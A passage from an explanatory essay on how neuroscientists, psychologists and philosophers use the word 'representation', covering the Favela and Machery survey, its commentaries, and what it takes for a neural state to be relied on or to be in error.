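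The thermostat passes at every level, if we grant it the goal of keeping a room warm. The bend of its strip depends on temperature, temperature matters to the goal, the switch can respond to the bend, and bending the strip by hand turns off the heating. The evidence for the rat's map is more mixed. The firing of place cells carries information about where the rat is, and researchers can read it fairly easily. But the firing sequences that run ahead to a food well don't depend on the rat's current surroundings in the same way, so they fit better as usable information for a future trip. Interfering with place cells changes behaviour, but no experiment has yet shown that the rat uses the relations among them. Because the scheme sorts representations by evidence rather than sophistication, the thermostat has the stronger case for being a *used* representation, even though the rat's map can do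 far more.

In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and none did the reverse. Baker and colleagues conclude that it matters less which level *really* is representation. Researchers can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a given level requires.

### What the survey found

Favela and Machery surveyed how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and also advertised online, and after exclusions they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read accounts of four invented experiments in which the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, reacted to pictures. Participants then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the brain's response, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly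 disagree").

| What the experiment described | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| a single neuron or a whole area | little or none |
| a response only to faces, or to houses too | psychologists were readier to say "represents" if it was only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| a mere correlation, or a role in a larger network | no effect found on "represents" |
| one response to a house by an area that responds to faces | neuroscientists and psychologists leaned against "misrepresents" |

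In the first experiment, the choice of description accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings, and the respondent's field for less than 1%. The experts' ratings for "represents" formed one cluster around the middle of the scale. Two opposed camps should have produced two clusters, so the survey found more hesitation than disagreement.

A reader suggested that scientists may hesitate to say a brain has made a mistake because they want to know much more first, and the reply under *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* (Favela and Machery, 2024) conceded that the data could not exclude this. Richmond's commentary adds that a concept can be useful without sorting things into kinds. Engineers model traffic as a fluid, but a survey asking them whether traffic *is* a fluid wouldn't test whether the model is useful. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, notes that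 the third experiment described only what the activity contributes to a network, not what evolution selected it for, so it didn't test the kind of function that matters in teleosemantics.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher who took part in the podcast discussion, worries that philosophers read papers on "neural representations" and conclude that science has established representations in the philosophers' own, richer sense. The survey undermines that inference, because its answers give little reason to think neuroscientists use the word in that sense. But even if the answers had been unanimous, we would learn only how researchers use the word. We still wouldn't know whether a frog's signal can be false.

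### Without the word

We can find out how much of a dispute is about a word by dropping the word and seeing who still disagrees. In the discussion that Middlebrooks transcribes, the neuroscientist John Krakauer reserved "representation" for moments of conscious use, so a memory nobody is recalling doesn't count. Machery replied that a map of Paris buried in a garden is still a map of Paris. But Krakauer agreed that the brain stores the information in a form it can later turn into something usable, so he and Machery disagree mostly about what to call it.

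Much of the dispute over the permissive view is also about what to call a representation. Nobody denies that the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, or that some relation among a teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat has the same structure as a corridor. If the permissive view only proposes calling such things representations, it is harmless, and engineers who talk this way make no mistake. The mistake is to infer from covariation alone that a system relies on a state, or that the state can be wrong.

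A system relies on a state if altering that state would change what the system does. An experimenter could test this, for example by changing the connections between a rat's place cells, without deciding whether to call the cells representations.

A state can be in error only if there is a standard for it that doesn't come from the person describing it. Tree rings have no such standard. A thermostat has one only because somebody built it to control the temperature of a room. The standard for a frog's perceptual state comes from how snapping at prey helped earlier frogs, and the standard for a trained network's state comes from the feedback that shaped the network. These are facts about each system's history, although people can disagree about which of them matter.

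Once we know the facts, it may not matter much whether we call the frog's signal false or say that the frog detected the wrong thing. It is harder to avoid talking about accuracy for a rat's map, which can be right about some places and wrong about others. If the rat uses the map, we have to explain its failed trips by specifying which places must be next to each other for each connection in the map to lead the rat correctly. In doing so, we describe when the map is accurate, even if we never call it a representation.
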